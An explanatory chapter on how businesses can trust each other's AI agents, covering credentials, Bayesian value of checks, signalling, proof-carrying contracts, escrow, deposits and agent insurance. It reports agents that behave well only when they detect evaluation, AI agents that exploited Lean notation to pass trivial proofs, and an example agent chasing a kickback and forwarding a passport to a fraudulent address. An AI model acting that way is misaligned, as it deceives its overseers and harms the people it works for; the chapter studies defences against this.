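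Friedman and Resnick also propose a pseudonym that its owner cannot replace. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies only one pseudonym per applicant in each market. The intermediary never sees the pseudonym it certifies because it uses a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. A supplier that cheats can then return only under an uncertified name, which others would distrust. If the applicants are companies, the intermediary would also have to detect when two have the same owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends binding each agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same principal.

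Existing registries offer much less protection. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a set of public registries where agents have identities and receive reviews, on three blockchains up to May 2026. Posting a review typically cost 0.3 to 5.5 US cents. Depending on the blockchain, 59 to 91% of reviewers behaved like coordinated fake identities. Without their reviews, 16 to 87% of the rated agents would have had no valid review left. ERC-8004 prohibits owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet.

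### Good behaviour under observation

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. The laboratory measured the emissions correctly, but the results were a poor guide to how much the cars polluted on the road.

An AI agent could pass a check by behaving differently when it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading language models can often recognise an evaluation. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

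The supplier might recognise the test drawing because it shows no new product. The manufacturer could instead mark each supplier's copy of the real files in the same way, but it would still learn of a leak only after it happened, if at all.

### Which openings each technique closes

| Technique | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection | None of the five openings | The supplier can enter terms it does not intend to honour |
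| Zero-knowledge proof | Reuse of an old proof for a different order | Any conduct outside the predicate |
| Commitment to a hidden rule | A change of rule after the check | Actions that the rule does not cover |
| Remote attestation | A change of program, if every session requires a new attestation | Other programs and people with access to the files |
| Sealed negotiation | Leaks through other channels during the talks | Use of the files after the deal |
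| Credentials | A new identity, if the issuer gives each company only one | A change of conduct under the same identity |

Signed mandates also stop an agent from exceeding its written limits, but they do not restrain a principal that wants to deceive.

None of the techniques prevents a supplier from proving something irrelevant, because the manufacturer decides what to ask. The manufacturer needs a question that suppliers who will keep the files secret can answer differently from suppliers who will sell them, and such a question may not exist.

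The supplier benefits from recognising a check only if some of its conduct goes unchecked. If every order requires a proof that the price follows the agreed rule, the supplier can't gain on price by telling test orders from real ones, but the proof doesn't protect the files.

### What a pass is worth

A check can be useful even if many deceivers pass it. Suppose 10% of suppliers are deceptive, and that 98% of honest suppliers and 80% of deceptive ones pass. For 1,000 suppliers, the results are:

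| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All | 962 | 38 | 1,000 |

Of the 962 suppliers that pass, 80 are deceptive, or 8.3%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

*P*(deceptive | pass) = (0.10 · 0.80) / (0.10 · 0.80 + 0.90 · 0.98) ≈ 0.083

Passing the check lowers the probability that a supplier is deceptive by less than two percentage points. A failure is more informative, since 20 of the 38 suppliers that fail are deceptive. But if the manufacturer rejects all 38, it loses 18 honest suppliers.

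If the deceivers adapt until 98% of them pass, 98 of the 980 passing suppliers are deceptive. The probability that a passing supplier is deceptive is back to 10%, so the manufacturer learns nothing from a pass, even though every signature and proof is valid.

A second check helps only if it stops some of the deceivers who passed the first. If it has the same pass rates and its results are independent of the first check's, the probability of deception after two passes falls to 6.9%. If it has the same weakness as the first, the same deceivers pass again and the probability stays above 8%.

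A pass can also increase the manufacturer's losses by making the manufacturer less cautious. Suppose it risks 10,000 euros with an unchecked supplier and 60,000 euros with one that has passed, and loses the whole amount if the supplier is deceptive. Its expected loss rises from 1,000 euros (10% of 10,000) to about 4,990 euros (8.3% of 60,000). To keep the expected loss at 1,000 euros, the manufacturer could risk only about 12,000 euros with a supplier that has passed. Risking 60,000 euros would keep the expected loss that low only if no more than about 15% of deceptive suppliers could pass. A larger order may earn enough to justify a larger expected loss, but the manufacturer has to account for that loss.

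Automation can make this mistake worse. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent may risk an arbitrarily large sum if it turns a reputation score directly into a payment decision.

A larger sum also gives the supplier more reason to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose good reputation brings it more business, which gives it both more to lose and more to steal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier earns 10% of the money customers entrust to it, could steal half of that money, and would then need 2,000 euros to start again under a new name. With 5,000 euros of business, it earns 500 euros whether it is honest or cheats. With 60,000 euros, it earns 6,000 euros if it is honest and 28,000 if it cheats.

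A supplier that cheats also loses future business, which may be enough to keep it honest. This loss is smaller if the supplier can quickly build a reputation under a new identity. Gatta and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the temptation to cheat grows as reputation improves. Their result is theoretical, and they do not measure how often real agents face these conditions.

Passing a check can even be a bad sign, as website seals show. Edelman compared about half a million popular websites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites for spam, unwanted software and other problems. Based on these data, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. Edelman's explanation is that untrustworthy sites were especially keen to get a seal and that TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. Judged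 by their later behaviour, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, stating that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both claims can be true, because a test may reject some applicants and still attract worse ones than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for problems that the seal did not cover. Edelman also served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, although this is too few for a firm conclusion. It also had a backlog of applications and later stopped accepting new ones.

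### When passing costs the deceiver more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when a check can separate two groups. In its example, an employer can't tell which applicants produce 1 unit of value and which produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but reaching level *y* costs the more productive group *y*/2 and the other group *y*.

The employer pays 2 to applicants who reach a required education level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises an applicant's pay by 1. Reaching it costs less productive applicants *y*\* and more productive applicants half that. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, because only the more productive applicants gain by meeting it. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing about their productivity.

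In the sensor purchase, the deceptive supplier also has more to gain from passing. With the earlier figures, an honest supplier earns 5,000 euros from the order, and a deceptive one earns another 3,000 by selling the files. A check separates them if passing costs the honest supplier less than 5,000 euros and the deceptive one more than 8,000. A zero-knowledge proof costs either of them almost nothing, so its cost doesn't deter the deceptive supplier.

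A waterproofing test separates good sensors from bad ones because a supplier with leaky sensors would have to redesign them to pass. But passing is no harder for a supplier that plans to sell the files. Spence notes that a signal may work for some jobs and not others because its cost may be related to one ability and not to another.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, reach a related result for AI agents. They assume that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. In a simple version of their model, users test agents before deciding what to let them do. If the more capable agents also have goals closer to the user's, the tests help users decide which agents to give more freedom. If those agents' goals are further from the user's, testing is futile and the best policy is to give all agents the same permissions. A test of data security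 could have this problem, because a supplier that is good at protecting files may also be good at hiding a leak.

A deceiver can also face the extra penalty after the check. *How online misinformation works* (2025) contrasts the peacock's tail, which takes a lot of resources to grow, with other animals' badges of dominance, which provoke attacks when they are false. A deposit works like the badge, since an honest supplier loses only the interest on it.

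If the manufacturer can prove half of all leaks, a deposit above 16,000 euros makes the order unprofitable for a supplier determined to sell the files. A deposit above 6,000 euros already makes selling them less profitable than keeping them secret. The supplier may then take the order and behave honestly for purely financial reasons, which is enough for the manufacturer.

### What the checks still achieve

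Lies that take no effort are common, and even a simple check can stop them. Anybody can claim to represent a sensor factory, but a signature check excludes impostors who don't have the factory's key. If only 10% of deceivers could pass, a pass would reduce the probability of deception from 10% to 1.1%. Deceivers may adapt, but this takes time and money, and some will look for an easier target.

Honest suppliers benefit too. Jin and colleagues argue that developers who can prove their safety measures will win customers in a market where trust is low. The manufacturer may also be willing to deal with an unknown supplier it would otherwise have to refuse.

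Checks also establish who is responsible. If the supplier signs a statement that only one program will receive the files, it cannot later deny making that promise. When the manufacturer discovers a leak, it can show a court what the supplier promised, or warn other customers. A deceptive supplier therefore stands to lose more by signing the statement than an honest one does, as signalling theory requires.

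This deterrent works only if somebody acts on the evidence. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

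## Enforcing terms at the moment of action

The manufacturer can make a breach impossible, or unprofitable for the supplier, instead of trying to judge what the supplier's agent intends. People have long relied on contracts and courts to trade with strangers this way. But damages cannot make a leaked design secret again, so *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes software that blocks a forbidden action before it happens.

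### How a proof-carrying contract works

The two sides write their contract in a formal language. The contract's clauses are conditions that must hold at all times, such as a budget, and its goal describes the finished job. An escrow holds money until the agent reaches the goal. The contract also lists the tools the agent may use, each with a model of everything a call to it could change.

1. Both sides use remote attestation to check that a program called the Airlock is running the agreed open software. The agent works inside the Airlock and can act on the outside world only through the contract's tools.
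2. To use a tool, the agent submits the call together with a proof that the clauses will hold throughout it.
3. The Airlock works out for itself which statement the agent has to prove, then checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the call runs. If not, nothing happens and the agent gets an error message.
4. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock releases the escrow. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock refunds it.

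Write *C*(*s*) for "the clauses hold in state *s*", and *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) for "a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* could lead to state *s′*". In simplified form, the agent must prove

*C*(*s*) and *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) ⇒ *C*(*s′*)

for every *s* that fits what the agent can see, and every *s′*. Suppose the budget is 2,000 euros, the agent has committed 900, and it wants to make a booking for 500. During the call the total is either 900 or 1,400 euros. Both are within the budget, so the proof is simple.

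The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, a call the model doesn't cover would pass, because a statement about all outcomes is true when there are none.

Finding a proof can be hard but checking one is easy, so the agent finds the proof and may use a separate proving program. Prices may change or mail may arrive while it searches. During this time, the Airlock keeps running a short control routine that reads the current state and closes the contract in time for the deadline. The agent's proof must still be valid after a stated number of these control steps, and the Airlock rejects any call that comes after that number.

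### The travel contract

In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa within 30 days. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock holds the passport and, in a separate escrow, the agency's fee of 300 euros.

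| What the agency's agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected | The hotel has no rating yet |
| Have the Belvedere rated, twice | 5 both times | The Airlock reuses the recorded rating |
| Have Hotel Aurora rated, then book a night for 900 euros | Booked | The rating is 8 and the total is within budget |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email from a supposed visa office | Rejected | The address is not the consulate's |
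| Collect the fee while the visa is pending | Rejected | The agent has not reached the goal |
| Collect the fee once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa | 300 euros released | The agent has proved the goal |

The Airlock rejects both calls without detecting the conflict of interest or the fraudulent email, because the agent cannot prove a false statement. The agent never sees the passport's contents, so it cannot copy them into another message. The family cannot withhold the fee at the end because the last step doesn't need its approval.

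With a proof-carrying contract, the agent can divide the money between nights in any way that stays within the budget. A fixed rule, such as a cap of 600 euros per night, could also protect the budget, but it would reject one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which together cost only 1,900.

### The guarantees and what they assume

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main guarantees. First, once the contract starts, its clauses hold at every instant until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. Second, the Airlock pays only if the goal holds when settlement begins, and terminates the contract only under the agreed conditions. If the contract has a deadline, the second guarantee also ensures that settlement or termination begins by then. Neither guarantee ensures that the agent finishes the job or that the bank completes the transfer.

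The definitions and proofs are also written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step. This establishes that the guarantees follow from the stated assumptions, but they hold in practice only if those assumptions are true of real banks and hotels.

One assumption is that the models of the tools are faithful. If a payment provider charges a fee above the limit it was given, the family's spending can exceed the budget even though every proof was valid. For payments, the Airlock therefore records the maximum amount before it sends the instruction, and never removes the entry. As long as the provider respects the limits,

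amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount recorded

Charges that arrive after the contract closes are then already counted. A hotel booking is harder to model because the hotel can still cancel after sending an authentic confirmation.

The Airlock must also be the agent's only way to act. If the agent had its own copy of the payment credentials, it could spend money without going through the Airlock. As with the attested guardrail, if an outside company provides the language model, that company sees what the agent reads.

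The parties also have to trust the attested software and the hardware it runs on. An accepted proof is useless if the software checked the wrong statement. In another system that accepts Lean proofs, AI agents have exploited this by changing the notation so that a trivial statement replaced the intended one. The Airlock avoids this by building the statement from the agreed definitions.

Finally, the clauses must match what the parties meant. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, lets an agent book a useless trip with the hotel on the wrong dates. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest software that shows the parties such outcomes before they sign. They have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs they need, how long this takes, or how much useful work gets done. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract.

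### Simpler ways to enforce terms

Many terms can be enforced with just a rule about which requests a system accepts. In *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), the caller signs each request together with the policy that governs it. Before the action runs, software at the receiving end checks the signature and that nobody has swapped the policy, then applies both the caller's policy and the resource's. Both policies must permit the action, either can forbid it, and the lower of their two spending limits applies.

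If the manufacturer lets its agent place orders of up to 60,000 euros and the supplier's order system accepts up to 55,000 from new customers, an order for 52,500 euros passes, but the supplier's system rejects one for 58,000. A policy can also require signed evidence of an earlier step. For example, the manufacturer's system could refuse to release the design files until it has the supplier's signature on a confidentiality agreement.

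These checks take less than a millisecond, although an optional check by a language model adds 150 to 500 milliseconds. The system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and raised no false alarms. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the cases are variations on 11 attack patterns that the researchers chose, and Rajagopalan works for a company that sells security software. Both sides must also trust the registry of keys and the store of policies. The system applies no restrictions where a policy is missing, so a company that forgets to write a rule goes without that protection.

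The main difference from a proof-carrying contract is that whoever writes the policy has to foresee which permitted requests could do harm. A rule that lets the agent use a PDF converter also lets it use one that secretly uploads the files. A proof-carrying contract would block the call to that converter, but only if the model of the converter included the upload.

#### Escrow

Escrow protects the buyer from paying for work that was never done, and the seller from going unpaid. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which one agent hires another to perform a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract pays once it has verified the proof.

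A smart contract cannot inspect a delivery of sensors, so somebody has to report what arrived. *TessIndex* (2026) gives this job to a group of verifiers, and the smart contract releases the money only after enough of them agree. The verifiers could confirm the carrier's signed delivery record, but a record of 5,000 delivered sensors doesn't show that the sensors work. If the manufacturer reports whether they work, it could reject good sensors to get its money back.

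Some agents need the client's money before they can start. In an example from *Quantifying Trust* (2026), an agent needs $10 from its client to carry out a conversion through a bank. The agent's fee goes into one escrow and the $10 into another. The agent must post collateral before receiving the $10, so the client can claim the collateral if the agent keeps the money.

#### Spending limits

A smart contract can check every payment against a spending limit without judging performance, but a hijacked agent could still spend the manufacturer's whole 60,000 euros on useless sensors. As an additional safeguard, Acharya describes agents that run in several enclaves at once, all of which must approve a payment, so one compromised copy cannot spend anything by itself.

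### Making a breach unprofitable

Where software can't block a breach, a deposit may deter it. Suppose the supplier could save *g* = 200 euros by using a cheaper seal than it promised. The manufacturer would discover and prove this with probability *p* = 0.8, and the supplier would then lose a deposit *B*. A supplier that cares only about money keeps its promise if

*pB* > *g*

The deposit must therefore exceed 200 / 0.8 = 250 euros. The less likely the manufacturer is to prove a breach, the larger the deposit has to be:

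| Probability of proving the breach | Gain from the breach | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 euros | 200 euros |
| 80% | 200 euros | 250 euros |
| 50% | 200 euros | 400 euros |
| 10% | 200 euros | 2,000 euros |
| 5% | 3,000 euros | 60,000 euros |

The last row covers the sale of the design files to a rival, assuming the manufacturer can prove only one leak in twenty. The supplier would have to deposit more than the whole order is worth, and few suppliers would agree to that.

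The required deposit is higher still if honest suppliers sometimes lose theirs by mistake. If this happens with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*B* > *g*. With *q* = 0.05, the deposit in the example rises from 250 to about 267 euros. An honest supplier then expects to lose about 13 euros per deal and will probably add this to its price.

#### A deposit that pays out automatically

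Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system that pays a fixed amount from a deposit when an agent breaks a promise. The company that operates the agent writes the promise as a program, for example that an email assistant writes only to listed recipients. It records the promise's hash in a smart contract and deposits money there. A claim works like this:

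1. While the agent works, software records its tool calls. After each one, it sends the customer a signed hash of the record so far.
2. A customer who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a bond.
3. The operator has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. If the record is missing or doesn't match the hashes, the customer wins.
4. Otherwise, the verifier runs the program on the record. If it finds a breach, the smart contract pays the customer and returns the bond. If not, the operator gets the bond.

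In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the program checks detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the missed violations depended on information that appeared only in conversation, such as whether the user had approved an action. When the software recorded this information in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8%. The false-positive rate was 6.7% with the original records and 7.4% with the structured ones.

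At these detection rates, deterring a 200-euro breach requires a payout of about 314 euros with the original records, or 251 with structured ones. This assumes customers notice every breach and file a claim. If they notice only half, both figures double. A deliberate cheat could also choose breaches that the records do not show, and then no affordable deposit would deter it.

The bond discourages speculative claims. If the payout is 250 euros and 6.7% of unfounded claims succeed, a customer who files them at random gains about 17 euros per claim on average, before counting lost bonds. A bond above about 18 euros makes this unprofitable, unless the customer can predict which records the program will misjudge.

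Another weakness is that all customers share the same reserve. Suppose the supplier has deposited 2,500 euros, enough for ten payouts of 250, and breaks its promise to 20 customers at once. It gains 4,000 euros and loses at most 2,500 if it then abandons the scheme. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of promises the supplier could break at the same time.

Deterrence also depends on somebody weighing the penalty, which an agent does not do if it has been hijacked or misunderstands its instructions. The deposit still compensates the customer and gives the company behind the agent a reason to supervise it.

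### Reputation and the law

A supplier caught cheating may also lose future business. If this would cost it *F* euros in profit, the condition for deterrence becomes *p*(*B* + *F*) > *g*. With *F* = 150 in the seal example, the deposit only has to exceed 100 euros.

This works only if other customers hear of the breach and can recognise the supplier. The ERC-8004 registries are a poor basis for it, partly because fake reviews are cheap. According to Xiong and colleagues, each agent's identity is a token its owner can transfer, so a supplier could buy one that already has good reviews. A single extreme review can also shift an agent's overall score. The standard includes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but it was not yet running on any of the three blockchains when the study ended in May 2026.

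Legal penalties are stronger because they fall on the company. As *The Agent Economy* points out, nobody can sue a piece of software, but the manufacturer can sue the supplier that uses it. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The Model Law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it.

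Some existing law can already hold parties responsible for what their automated systems do. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

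For the design files, the manufacturer would rely on a confidentiality agreement and trade secret law. EU law protects a trade secret only if its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Evidence that the manufacturer checked the supplier's enclave before sending the files could therefore help it in court, even if the check did not prevent a leak. The manufacturer would still have to prove that the supplier was responsible for the leak.

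The supplier may struggle to recover its losses from the company that provides its agent. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A supplier that pays 100 euros a month could normally recover at most 1,200 euros, however much the leak cost.

### What enforcement cannot reach

Terms are hardest to enforce on information that has already been disclosed. An Airlock could hold the design files while the supplier's agent prepares a quotation and block any attempt to send them elsewhere. As with a sealed negotiation, this protection ends once the supplier wins the order and its engineers need the drawings. The manufacturer can reduce the damage by disclosing less, for instance by giving the company that makes the housing only the housing drawing.

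Quality often requires judgement, because a contract can't define good workmanship as precisely as it can require 98 of 100 sampled sensors to pass a waterproofing test. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert, such as the model that rates the hotels, and treat its verdict as final so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better answer. However, a hotel could still write its description to get a higher rating from the model, and the Airlock would enforce the mistaken rating. Hua and colleagues exclude such judgements and accept only rules that a program can check against the record.

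Other agents, as well as the supplier's staff, can act outside the channel the software controls. If the supplier's agent passes work to an agent whose actions nobody records, a breach by that second agent will not appear in the records. Hua and colleagues leave this case for future research.

Reliable enforcement can harm people outside the contract. Two sensor makers could use a proof-carrying contract to hold each other to a price-fixing agreement, and the Airlock would enforce it like any other contract. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring additional approval for certain contracts, but someone other than the parties would have to decide which ones.

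### What the parties still have to check first

When a proof-carrying contract enforces the terms, the parties need to check the Airlock, the evidence that the tools behave as modelled, and the clauses before a deal, but they no longer need to examine each other's agents. Much of this work is reusable because the same Airlock and payment tool can serve the next supplier. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend recording who is responsible for each unproved assumption, what evidence supports it, and what happens if it fails.

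Even when software enforces the terms, the manufacturer still needs credentials that confirm who has signed, because a contract with a newly created company that owns nothing is worth little beyond the deposit. A signed mandate shows that the buyer's agent may commit the money, and the escrow confirms that the money exists.

Checking a supplier beforehand also helps the manufacturer set the deposit, which depends on what the supplier could gain from a breach and how likely the breach is to be discovered. A supplier that also works for the manufacturer's rival can probably sell the files more easily, and should post a larger deposit or not receive them. The manufacturer could ask every supplier for a quote based on a simplified drawing, then send the complete files only to the winner, after checking that company more thoroughly.
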